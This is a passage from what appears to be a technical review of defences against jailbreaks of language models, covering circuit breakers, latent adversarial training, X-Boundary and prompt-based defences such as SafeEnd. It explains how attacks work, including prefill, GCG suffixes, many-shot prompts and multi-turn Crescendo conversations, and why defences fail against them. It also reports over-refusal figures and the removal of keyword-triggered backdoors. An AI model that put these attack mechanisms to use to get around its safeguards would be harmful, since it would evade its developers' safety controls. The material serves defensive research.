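The weight on rerouting falls from α to α/2 during training, while the weight on retention rises from zero to α/2. Training therefore focuses at first on disrupting the model's internal states on harmful text, then gives increasing weight to preserving its states on harmless text. The two losses can still differ in influence when their weights are equal, because the rerouting loss is based on a cosine, which can't exceed 1, while the retention loss is a distance, which can.

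Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, to both user and assistant text. They trained small add-on matrices in the layers up to the 20th instead of changing the weights directly. Training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one GPU, far less than Anthropic's longest adversarial fine-tuning run, which used a billion tokens.

### Attack success and capability

The researchers tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful requests from HarmBench, both without an attack and with nine kinds of attack. The table shows some of the results. The embedding attack optimises the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, which requires access to the model's weights.

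| Measure | Mistral, before | Mistral, after | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: direct request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Attack success: PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Attack success: optimised suffix (GCG) | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attack success: prefill | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attack success: embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
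| Attack success: average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Open LLM average | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Refusals on WildChat | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

A comparison with R2D2, a version of Mistral that HarmBench trained against GCG suffixes, supports targeting harmful answers. GCG succeeded against R2D2 7.8% of the time, slightly less often than against the circuit breakers. But PAIR, which rewrites the request in ordinary language, succeeded against R2D2 59.9% of the time, and R2D2 scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench.

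The method also worked on a model that could call software tools. Zou and colleagues gave Llama 3 a set of 100 requests for harmful actions and forced each reply to begin with the name of the tool. The method reduced the share of requests the model carried out from 82% to 14%, while the model's score on a benchmark of ordinary tool use rose slightly.

The protection depends on which harms the training data covers. When the researchers trained Mistral only on chemical and biological harms, attacks in that category succeeded 0.4% of the time, but requests for help with illegal activities succeeded 41.4% of the time. Training on a broader category of harmful content kept the rate below 5% in all six categories. Developers who use circuit breakers can therefore worry less about unfamiliar attacks, but they still have to anticipate which kinds of answers would be harmful.

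The Open LLM score averages six benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Winogrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The leaderboard they come from usually runs all of them except TruthfulQA as few-shot tests, but the paper doesn't give the number of examples used. The HellaSwag score fell by about two points in both models, and no other score fell by more than 0.6 points.

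So the models could still handle prompts with harmless examples. But unlike the parity and flipped-label tasks, these tests don't require a model to learn a new rule from its prompt.

Zou and colleagues tested whether circuit breakers make models refuse harmless requests, using 500 such requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted incoherent replies as refusals. With circuit breakers, Mistral's refusals rose from 10 to 17, which could be chance, but Llama 3's rose from 11 to 31 (6.2%). They point out that this is still far below the 20.6% they measured for Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time. For a developer deciding whether to add circuit breakers to Llama 3, the relevant comparison is with the original Llama 3, which refused about a third as many of these requests.

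### What changing the training data and loss showed

The researchers also trained Llama 3 without refusals in the retain set. The average success rate of six attacks fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 8.0 to 7.7. One possible reason is that refusals and harmful answers follow the same requests, so their activations overlap. Without a penalty for disturbing refusals, training can disrupt everything associated with a harmful request, and this may also disrupt some ordinary behaviour.

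Neither change is large, and the paper gives no error bars. Ackerman and Panickssery's confidence interval for a change in MT-Bench score was wide enough to include a difference of 0.3 points, so the loss of capability may be partly noise.

Deleting the requests from some harmful examples cut the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5% and lowered the MT-Bench score by only 0.1 points.

Zou and colleagues also compared their rerouting loss with one from an earlier method for removing dangerous knowledge, which pushes activations towards a fixed random direction. Training with the earlier loss failed to converge on Llama 3. On Mistral, attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time with the earlier loss and 7.0% with rerouting, but the earlier loss also gave a lower MT-Bench score, 7.1 compared with 7.5. In both experiments, the version that disrupted the model's internal states more stopped more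 attacks and left the model somewhat less capable.

### Conversations that approach a harmful request gradually

The Crescendo attack spreads a harmful request over several turns. Each message looks fairly innocent and builds on the model's previous reply, until the model gives an answer it would have refused to give if asked directly. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran an automated version on Llama 3 8B with and without Zou's circuit breakers. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns per attempt.

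The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the one with circuit breakers. These rates are uncertain because another language model scored the attempts, and its scores didn't always match the researchers' definition of success. Even so, 54.2% is far above the 3.8% average in Zou's tests. The effect of circuit breakers also varied with the attack's goal, with the success rate falling from 56% to 7% for one goal and rising from 53% to 63% for another.

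To find out why the circuit breakers so often failed to trigger, Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five successful conversations they had conducted by hand. They kept the final harmful reply fixed, varied how many of the preceding exchanges the model could see, and measured how the activations for the reply's words changed.

For this, they trained a small classifier on activations from Zou's two data sets, all from single requests and their answers. It distinguished harmful from harmless tokens in unseen examples with over 99% accuracy. When they applied it to the Crescendo replies, the share of tokens it labelled harmful usually dropped sharply once the model's context included one earlier exchange, and it tended to drop further as they added more. With the whole conversation in context, the activations were closer to those for harmless text. When they replaced the conversation with a direct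 request for the same content, the harmful share rose again.

This is evidence against the assumption that a harmful answer has the same activations whatever attack produced it. The circuit breakers learned to reroute activations like those in their training data, which came from openly harmful requests and answers. After a gradual conversation, the same answer produces different activations, so the circuit breakers may not reroute them.

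Role tags made almost no difference. When the researchers pasted the earlier exchanges into a single user message, the classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. They don't consider this a practical attack because the attacker would have to write the assistant's replies, but attackers do write those replies in a many-shot jailbreak. Hiding the model's earlier replies from it increased the harmful share in some conversations and had much less effect in others, which suggests that the user's messages were often the main influence.

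The explanation is plausible but rests on five conversations, one kind of attack and one underlying model. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may also have picked up some other difference between its training examples and the Crescendo conversations. Length is an obvious candidate, since the classifier was trained only on single exchanges. The researchers could have tested this by putting an unrelated harmless conversation before a direct harmful request and its answer. If the harmful share fell there too, the cause would be the length of the context rather than the gradual approach.

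Later adaptive attacks and human multi-turn tests got past circuit breakers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers attack Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls, and the attacks had a success rate of 70.4%. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, so the multi-turn failures fall outside those claims, but adaptive attacks that need only one turn do not.

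### Drawing the boundary more exactly

One remedy is to add harmful multi-turn conversations to the circuit breaker set. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *X-Boundary* that this works but makes the model refuse many more harmless requests. They traced the extra refusals to borderline requests, such as a question about a drug's harmful effects. The activations for safe answers to these requests lie close to those for harmful answers, so ordinary circuit breakers disrupt both.

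Their method, X-Boundary, makes two changes. It adds 500 borderline requests with safe, helpful answers to the retain set, and it adds a third loss:

L_separate = max(0, cos(h(refusal), h₀(borderline answer)))

This pushes the activations for refusals until they are perpendicular to those for safe borderline answers. When the retain set includes refusals, rerouting tends to move the activations for harmful text towards those for refusals, so separating refusals from borderline answers should also separate harmful answers from borderline ones.

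Lu and colleagues added the components one at a time to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. ActorAttack is another multi-turn attack. The over-refusal rate here is a simple average over the XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench and PHTest benchmarks.

| Training | ActorAttack success | Average over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 8.2% |
| Circuit breakers with single-turn data | 63.0% | 12.4% |
| Multi-turn data added | 15.5% | 31.0% |
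| Borderline answers added | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| Separation loss added (X-Boundary) | 17.5% | 11.9% |

The second row is consistent with Bullwinkel's finding that single-turn circuit breakers do little against multi-turn attacks. It may also explain why Zou and colleagues measured so little over-refusal. Their training data was single-turn, and most of the increase in over-refusal came when Lu's team added multi-turn data. WildChat also consists of everyday requests, which are much easier to tell from harmful ones than the borderline requests in these benchmarks.

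X-Boundary is named for its new separation loss, but adding borderline requests with answers to the training data reduced over-refusal more, by about 12 points on average compared with about 8 for the loss. The data helped mainly on OR-Bench and PHTest, which use prompts written by language models. The borderline requests in the training data came from the same source as OR-Bench, although the researchers removed any that overlapped with the test. The separation loss also lowered over-refusal on XSTest and OKTest, which people wrote, so it matters more for requests unlike those in training.

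Lu and colleagues compared X-Boundary with circuit breakers trained on the same multi-turn data. The attack success rates below are averages over three multi-turn attacks, ActorAttack, Crescendo and RedQueen.

| Model | Attack success: original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary | Over-refusal: original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 9.0% | 9.2% | 9.4% | 34.8% | 14.8% |
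| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.2% | 11.0% | 13.7% | 8.2% | 31.1% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 12.8% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 45.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.0% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 4.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% |

X-Boundary protects slightly less but greatly reduces over-refusal. On PHTest, however, Llama 3's refusal rate still doubled, from 13.7% to 28.7%. MMLU scores fell by less than a point with either method, so a developer who looked only at MMLU would have missed the main difference between them.

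For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the published refusal rates for circuit breakers and ordinary refusal training are identical on both XSTest and OKTest, which suggests a copying error. The gap between circuit breakers and X-Boundary is just as clear on the other two benchmarks, so the conclusion probably holds.

The tests on two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, have a similar problem. X-Boundary's refusal rates for the two models are identical on all four benchmarks, so at least one set is probably a mistake. The attack results don't have this problem, and they show that ordinary circuit breakers protected these models much less than the others. HarmBench requests succeeded 55% and 60% of the time before circuit-breaker training and 53% and 58% after it. X-Boundary lowered the rates to 13% and 21%. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models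 may represent harmful text differently. Whatever the cause, Zou's results on models from 2023 and 2024 may not carry over to newer reasoning models.

Independent evidence on over-refusal is harder to find, partly because Zou's team had trained on XSTest. To test this more fairly, *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) retrained both of the team's models without XSTest. The Mistral version refused many of the harmless XSTest prompts, usually by producing gibberish. The Llama version did much better and was only slightly behind the paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to make a small model reason about whether a request is safe.

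Two other successors also change the losses. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) claims to reduce attack success by up to 95% in its best result, with minimal effect on general capability. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) generalises both that method and circuit breakers by adding a term for harmless text. On Mistral, it did only slightly better than circuit breakers on one measure of harmfulness.

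### Harmful examples in the prompt

None of these experiments used a many-shot jailbreak. If circuit breakers did stop one, they would work differently from the fine-tuning methods. Harmful examples could still make the model more likely to begin a harmful answer, but beginning it would disrupt the model's activations and make the rest of the answer very improbable. In the power law, this would correspond to a high floor K, which protects a model at every prompt length.

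Circuit breakers may work better against many-shot prompts than against Crescendo. Crescendo keeps harmful content out of the conversation until the end, while a many-shot prompt is full of it, much like the text that the training rerouted. Zou and colleagues also found that the disruption can start before the model generates anything. When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the activations usually began to change while the model was still processing it. But their training texts were short, so the method might not work on many-shot prompts that run to tens of thousands of tokens.

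If the circuit breakers do trigger on harmful examples, they could also interfere with legitimate uses of such examples. A content moderator might give a model fifty labeled abusive comments and ask it to label the next. A model whose activations are disrupted when it reads abuse couldn't learn the moderator's rule. The WildChat test wouldn't reveal this, because it included only non-toxic requests. A better test would measure how well a model learns to label hateful comments from examples, before and after circuit breaking, with the same number of harmless comments as a control.

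## Latent adversarial training: practising against disturbed internal states

Circuit breakers make a model's activations break down when it processes harmful text. Latent adversarial training (LAT) also works on activations, but it disturbs them only during training, so that the model learns to behave well despite the disturbance. It is called "latent" because the activations are hidden inside the model, and "adversarial" because it searches for the disturbances that do the most damage.

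One of the teams that developed LAT tested it on a many-shot attack, which the consistency training and circuit breaker teams did not do. The attack's success rate fell to zero on two models, although neither had been trained on many-shot prompts.

### A search inside the training loop

Each round of training has two steps. The inner step finds a small disturbance that makes the model misbehave on a given prompt. The outer step changes the weights so that the model gives the right response with the disturbance still in place. Casper, Schulze and colleagues write this as a single problem in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024):

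min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ], where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The prompt is xᵢ, and yᵢ is the response the model should give. The function f is the layers up to the disturbed one, g is the layers after it, and θ is the weights of both. The disturbance δᵢ is a list of numbers added to the activations. The loss L is high when the model gives the right response a low probability. The inner step chooses δᵢ to raise L, and the outer step adjusts θ to lower it.

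The inner problem can't be solved exactly in a large network, so the training procedure takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and shrinks the disturbance back to size ε whenever it exceeds that limit. Without the limit, the search could replace the activations with anything, and the prompt would no longer determine the right response.

Suppose a model refuses whenever a single activation is above 1, and a harmful request sets that activation to 1.5. With ε = 1, the inner step can lower it to 0.5, where the model complies. The outer step then changes the weights until the model also refuses at 0.5. After this, a new jailbreak that lowers the activation by 0.8 will fail, even though the training didn't include it. One that lowers it by 1.2 may still succeed.

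### Why a disturbance might stand in for an unknown attack

A jailbreak changes a model's answer by changing its activations. If the model behaves well throughout a region of activations, it resists every prompt that leads into that region, including prompts that nobody has written yet. The adversarial search can also reach activations that no real text would produce. This makes the training a stricter test than any text attack of the same size, but some of it may be wasted on those activations.

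The talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* compares attacks on a model's internals to the safety factor in construction, where engineers may design a building to hold five times its maximum expected load.

Searching activations also takes much less computation than searching text. Activations vary continuously, so the training procedure can calculate which small change would raise the loss most. Text consists of separate tokens, so a method such as GCG has to try many replacements.

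The evidence that this protects against unknown attacks is mixed. Casper and colleagues compared latent training with training on disturbed inputs, but did not test either against jailbreaks. On images, by their measure, latent training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack by 68% more than input training did. On text classification, the advantage was only about 1%. They also tried to remove trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) from Llama 2 7B. Latent training did better on one data set and worse on the other, and some settings of both methods made the trojans more entrenched.

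*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. The researchers took five models that others had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared, and retrained them without using the keywords. A separate model scored the safety of the answers. After ordinary preference training, the models' average scores with the keyword present ranged from −12.7 to −1.3. With latent disturbances added to the same training, they ranged from 0.0 to 2.8. These models scored between 3.1 and 4.3 without the keyword, so it still had some effect. The researchers didn't need to know the keyword, but they did need a rough idea of the behaviour it triggered.

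### Untargeted and targeted disturbances

Casper's version is untargeted, meaning the inner step only has to make the right response less likely. The disturbed model might comply with a harmful request, or it might write nonsense.

Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted version, in which the inner step aims for a particular harmful answer. Each harmful request in their data comes with a refusal c and a harmful answer r. With P as the probability the disturbed model assigns to a response, the inner step minimises

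L_attack = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

This makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The outer step minimises the reverse, plus a term for ordinary behaviour:

L_model = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r)) + L_benign

L_benign uses harmless conversations without any disturbance. For Llama 2 7B, it was the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the answers in those conversations. For Llama 3 8B, it was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and the new model's, which penalises any change in how the model responds. The divergence generally preserved abilities better, possibly because it doesn't require a capable model to imitate answers that may be worse than its own.

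The researchers disturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit on the disturbance, and only at the prompt tokens. In a comparison on Llama 3, untargeted training reduced general ability less than targeted training did. Its protection was similar or slightly weaker against most attacks, but much weaker against prefill attacks and GCG.

### Results on Llama 2 and Llama 3

Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with two simpler methods. Refusal training uses the loss above without a disturbance. Embedding-space training applies the disturbance to the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, before the first layer. They also trained Llama 2 with R2D2, the defence based on GCG suffixes.

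The first table shows the drawbacks. Compliance is the share of harmless requests, written in the style of the harmful ones, that the model answered. Compute is measured relative to refusal training alone.

| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Compliance | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 46.4% | 6.33 | 97.6% | 0 |
| Llama 2, refusal training | 45.6% | 6.32 | 93.6% | 1 |
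| Llama 2, R2D2 | 44.1% | 5.69 | 93.8% | 6,558 |
| Llama 2, refusal and embedding | 44.8% | 6.22 | 94.4% | 9 |
| Llama 2, refusal, embedding and LAT | 45.4% | 5.86 | 96.2% | 9 |
| Llama 3, original | 63.8% | 8.39 | 100% | 0 |
| Llama 3, refusal training | 63.9% | 8.36 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3, refusal, embedding and LAT | 61.3% | 8.29 | 99.8% | 9 |

The second gives attack success rates. AutoPrompt is another method that optimises text automatically.

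| Model and training | Direct request | PAIR | Prefill | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 0% | 17.7% | 27.7% | 8.2% | 16.8% | 20.8% |
| Llama 2, refusal training | 2.2% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 11.1% | 21.0% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, R2D2 | 0% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 0% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama 2, refusal and embedding | 0.2% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0% |
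| Llama 2, refusal, embedding and LAT | 0% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3, original | 8.6% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 15.1% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3, refusal training | 0% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3, refusal, embedding and LAT | 0% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |

The full combination resisted attacks about as well as R2D2 or better, with roughly 700 times less computation. But on Llama 2, embedding-space training produced most of the improvement. Adding LAT lowered attack success rates by at most 1.4 points and the MT-Bench score by 0.36. Llama 3 lost about 2.5 points on MMLU with the full combination, but not with refusal training alone. There is no Llama 3 version with embedding-space training but without LAT, so LAT's separate effect on that model is unknown.

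The researchers also found ordinary-language prompts that still worked on the trained Llama 3. Later attacks designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded against models trained this way.

### The many-shot result

The attack in the last column combined a many-shot prompt with a GCG suffix. The paper doesn't state how many examples the prompt contained. Llama 3 8B's 8,192-token window would hold about 65 examples at the earlier rate of 125 tokens each, so the attack on that model was probably much shorter than the longest ones Anil and colleagues tried.

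The examples may also have contributed little. On the original Llama 3, the suffix alone succeeded 19.7% of the time, and the suffix with examples succeeded 16.5% of the time. On Llama 2, adding the examples raised the success rate by only four percentage points. Anil and colleagues had found that such suffixes lose much of their effect in longer prompts, so the two attacks may have interfered with each other. Testing the examples alone would have been more informative.

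The attacks' starting success rates depend heavily on the judge. The tables use StrongREJECT, which its developers designed to avoid counting failed attacks as successes. Under HarmBench's judge, the combined attack's success rate on the original Llama 2 rose from 20.8% to 94.9%, compared with 41.7% for the suffix alone. On Llama 3 it rose to 32.3%, still below the 59.6% for the suffix alone. Adding the examples therefore made the attack much more successful on Llama 2 by HarmBench's measure, and a defence that stopped it there would be impressive.

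Embedding-space training, with no latent disturbances, reduced the many-shot attack's success rate on Llama 2 to zero according to both judges. This is encouraging for adversarial training on continuous disturbances in general, but it doesn't show that disturbing deeper layers helps against many-shot attacks.

A rate of zero at one unstated length also can't show whether the training changed the intercept, the slope or the floor.

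Training with a size limit of ε prepares the model for activation shifts up to about that size. Harmful examples shift the final question's activations further in longer prompts, and if a few hundred examples push the shift past ε, the protection could disappear. In that case the NLL might stay flat over a range of prompt lengths and then fall steeply. No formula comparable to Fu and colleagues' bound converts ε into a number of examples. As with activation consistency training, the model can also still attend to the examples while it writes its answer.

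### What the cost measures leave out

None of the three measures of side effects tests whether the model can still learn from examples. The MT-Bench version is single-turn, and the compliance test only checks whether the model refuses.

A model trained to hold its answer steady while its activations are disturbed might also become less responsive to harmless examples, because these also work by changing the activations of the question that follows them. This experiment disturbed activations only for harmful requests, which should limit the problem. But L_benign, the term meant to preserve ordinary behaviour, used a general collection of conversations, and nothing required the model to learn a new rule from its prompt.

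In another experiment in the same paper, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books, then put a summary of the series in the prompt to see whether the knowledge would return. They scored how often the model mentioned details that were not in the prompt: 57.5% for the original model, 11.6% after training without latent disturbances, and 3.9% after training with them. Latent training therefore made it harder for context to revive a behaviour that the developer had tried to remove. A many-shot defence needs the same effect, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model could still use context for other purposes.

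The compliance test, which showed a 99.8% compliance rate, also seems to have missed a large increase in over-refusal. In a later comparison on OR-Bench, targeted LAT raised Llama 3 8B's refusal rate from 10.0% to 38.4%. That comparison used different training data and settings, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

### Target-free training

The comparison comes from *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which argues that earlier versions of LAT cover too narrow a range of harmful behaviour. Targeted training repeatedly pushes the model towards a fixed harmful answer, so the model mostly practises against direct compliance. Real jailbreaks also lead models to give harmful answers as role-play, as code or in another language.

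Their inner step looks for a whole set of disturbances at once and uses no harmful answers as targets. It adds each disturbance v₁, …, v_K, all of the same size, to an early layer while the model reads a batch of harmful requests. It then measures how far each one shifts the activations at a deeper layer, where Chen and colleagues expect the model's choice of behaviour to show up. Averaging the shift from vₖ over the batch gives a vector cₖ, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix C. The search chooses the disturbances that maximise

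‖C‖_* = the sum of the singular values of C

The singular values measure how far the columns extend in perpendicular directions. For two columns of length 1, the singular values sum to √2, or about 1.41, if the columns are identical and to 2 if they are perpendicular. The search therefore favours shifts that differ from one another. It also favours large shifts that are consistent across requests, because inconsistent ones partly cancel in the average.

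This formula has no term for harm, and a large shift could make the model incoherent, so Chen and colleagues checked what it wrote. In one run with 64 disturbances, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with random disturbances to 67% after nine steps, and the harmful outputs became more varied in meaning.

The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all the disturbances. It also trains the model to answer harmless requests as the original model would, even with a disturbance present.

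The researchers tested three models against seven kinds of attack and scored the answers with StrongREJECT, where lower is safer. The first column of figures below gives the average score across all seven. The AlpacaEval scores are relative to the original model, which is set at 50, and the last column averages scores on tests of science, mathematics and common misconceptions.

| Model and training | Average harm score | Code-based attack | OR-Bench refusals | AlpacaEval | Academic tests |
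|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6% | 50.0 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, targeted | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5% | 47.5 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, target-free | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5% | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% | 50.0 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, targeted | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% | 46.3 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, target-free | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% | 47.6 | 63.1 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2% | 50.0 | 58.1 |
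| Mistral 7B, targeted | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% | 47.0 | 56.8 |
| Mistral 7B, target-free | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2% | 48.5 | 57.3 |

The code-based attack fits their criticism best. Targeted training barely reduced the attack's harm score, while target-free training cut it by more than 60% on every model. On Llama 3, this attack accounts for about two thirds of target-free training's advantage over targeted training.

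Target-free training also caused fewer unnecessary refusals than targeted training, but the rate was still about twice the original model's on Qwen and Llama and more than three times on Mistral. These figures may understate the problem, because the training data included 1,000 harmless borderline requests from OR-Bench, the same benchmark used for testing, although the test requests were different.

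Chen and colleagues credit the variety of the disturbances for the improvement. In an experiment on Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar disturbances worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked much better than training with a single targeted one. This shows that more than 64 are unnecessary, but showing that variety matters more than number would require a comparison with 64 similar disturbances. The researchers also acknowledge that adding a fixed vector produces only straight-line changes to the activations, while real jailbreaks may change them in more complicated ways.

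None of the seven attacks was a many-shot jailbreak, which uses a long run of harmful examples. That includes the one called "FewShot", which the paper attributes to 2022 work on using language models to find harmful prompts.

The effect on learning from examples may be a bigger concern with target-free training than with the targeted version. Sheshadri and colleagues left harmless prompts undisturbed, whereas target-free training teaches the model to give its usual answer to a harmless prompt even when its activations have been shifted. Useful examples also shift activations, so this training could weaken their effect. The model may be able to distinguish the two kinds of shift, since the disturbances come from a search on harmful requests and may not resemble the effect of a user's examples. A flipped-label test before and after training would help to show whether it can.

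## Adding a safety example or warning to the prompt

The defences described so far change a model's weights. A developer can also add text to the prompt that steers the model towards refusing. This requires no training and works even when the developer can use the model only through another company's service. The added text can include examples of refusal, which might teach the model to refuse in the same way that an attacker's harmful examples can teach it to comply. How well this defence works depends heavily on where the text goes in the prompt.

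Like input sanitization, the method only works if the developer controls the final prompt.

### Refusals first, or warnings on both sides

Anil and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt on Claude 2.0, against attacks of 8 to 205 shots. In one test, they put 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal from Claude, before the attack. In the other, they put a warning paragraph before the attack and a short reminder after it. They told the model in the warning that the question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that it was free to refuse. In the reminder, they told it to reply only if doing so did not conflict with its principles.

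At 205 shots, the refusals lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%, while the warnings lowered it to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter attacks. The main text presents these figures as covering only deceptive requests, but the appendix describes 256 questions from all four categories of harm. The appendix is probably right, because the undefended rates reported elsewhere in the paper average 59% across the categories, close to the 61% here, compared with 73% for deception alone.

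The two tests differed in more than one way, since the warnings were instructions instead of examples and part of the warning text came after the attack. The team did not test the paragraph and the reminder separately, so it is unclear which of them produced the effect.

The effect of these warnings on harmless use is also unknown. If every message has a warning before and after it that someone may be trying to trick the model, the model could refuse more harmless requests or rely less on a user's harmless examples. Anil and colleagues left this trade-off to future work.

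### Why a few refusals lose to many harmful examples

The first of these methods, called in-context defence, comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. (This is a different team from the one that reversed the labels in few-shot tasks.) Their theory treats the model as a mixture of a harmful source and a safe one, as Wolf and colleagues did. If λ is the weight of the harmful source and each example favours one source by at least Δ on a logarithmic scale, then the number of harmful examples that is enough to bring the model within ε of the harmful source's behaviour is

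(1/Δ)·(ln 2 + ln 1/λ + ln 1/ε)

The formula for refusals uses 1 − λ instead of λ. If λ is one in a million, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, an attacker needs about 17 harmful examples, while a defender needs 3 refusals because the model already tends to respond safely.

This calculation covers prompts with only one kind of example. When a prompt contains both kinds, the log-odds formula given earlier adds up their evidence. If each example counts equally, 20 refusals cancel 20 of the attacker's 205 harmful examples and leave 185, so the small effect that Anthropic measured is about what one would expect.

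Wei and colleagues saw the same weakness on a smaller scale when they put refusals before harmful examples in prompts for Vicuna-7B. The table gives attack success rates.

| Refusals placed first | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

Anthropic's team thought a defence would be impractical if the developer had to lengthen it to match each attack. Wei and colleagues also mentioned the option of putting the refusals after the conversation.

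### SafeEnd: one refusal after the request

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* introduced SafeEnd in May 2026. SafeEnd adds one fixed safety example to the end of every prompt. The example is a question about how to bypass system security checks, answered with "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." It therefore comes after both the harmful examples and the attacker's request.

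The researchers tested SafeEnd on two open models and two commercial ones, with Meta's safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 as the judge. The table gives success rates on HarmBench requests for a many-shot attack, which they describe as having 32 shots, and for Crescendo, which approaches a harmful request gradually. In-context defence here means ten refusals.

| Model | Many-shot: undefended | In-context defence | SafeEnd | Crescendo: undefended | SafeEnd |
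|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 57.0% | 0.0% |

In another experiment, they moved the refusal to different places in the prompts for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
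| No refusal added | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 0.0% |

The same sentence was very effective at the end of the prompt but nearly useless at the start. This suggests that the closing reminder in Anthropic's test may have mattered more than the opening paragraph.

SafeEnd's protection held as the researchers increased the attack from 32 to 256 shots. The attack's success rate stayed at or below about 4.2% for Llama, 3.5% for Qwen, 2.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A high floor in the power law would produce a flat rate like this. But the researchers did not measure NLL, so a slow decline in resistance could have gone unnoticed.

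The undefended rates in this test conflict with those in the first table. The first table gives Qwen's 32-shot rate as 39.5%, but in this test the rate is 22.0% at 32 shots and reaches 39.5% at 256. Similarly, the first table gives Llama's 32-shot rate as 63.5%, which in this test is its peak, at 64 shots. The first table probably lists each model's highest rate over all lengths and mislabels it as the 32-shot rate. If so, SafeEnd would still reduce Qwen's 32-shot rate substantially, from 22.0% to about 3.5%. The paper also reports a mean attack success rate of 2.8% for Llama with SafeEnd, but the individual figures average 2.3%.

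The success rates of Crescendo and X-Teaming, another multi-turn attack, fell to 0.0% on all four models and both sets of harmful requests. This is harder to explain, because the many-shot attack that SafeEnd was designed to stop still succeeded about 4% of the time. If SafeEnd was active on every turn and made the models refuse the innocent opening messages, it would have stopped the attacks at the start, but it would also have stopped many ordinary conversations. The paper doesn't report how the models replied to those opening messages.

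### Examples as small fine-tuning steps

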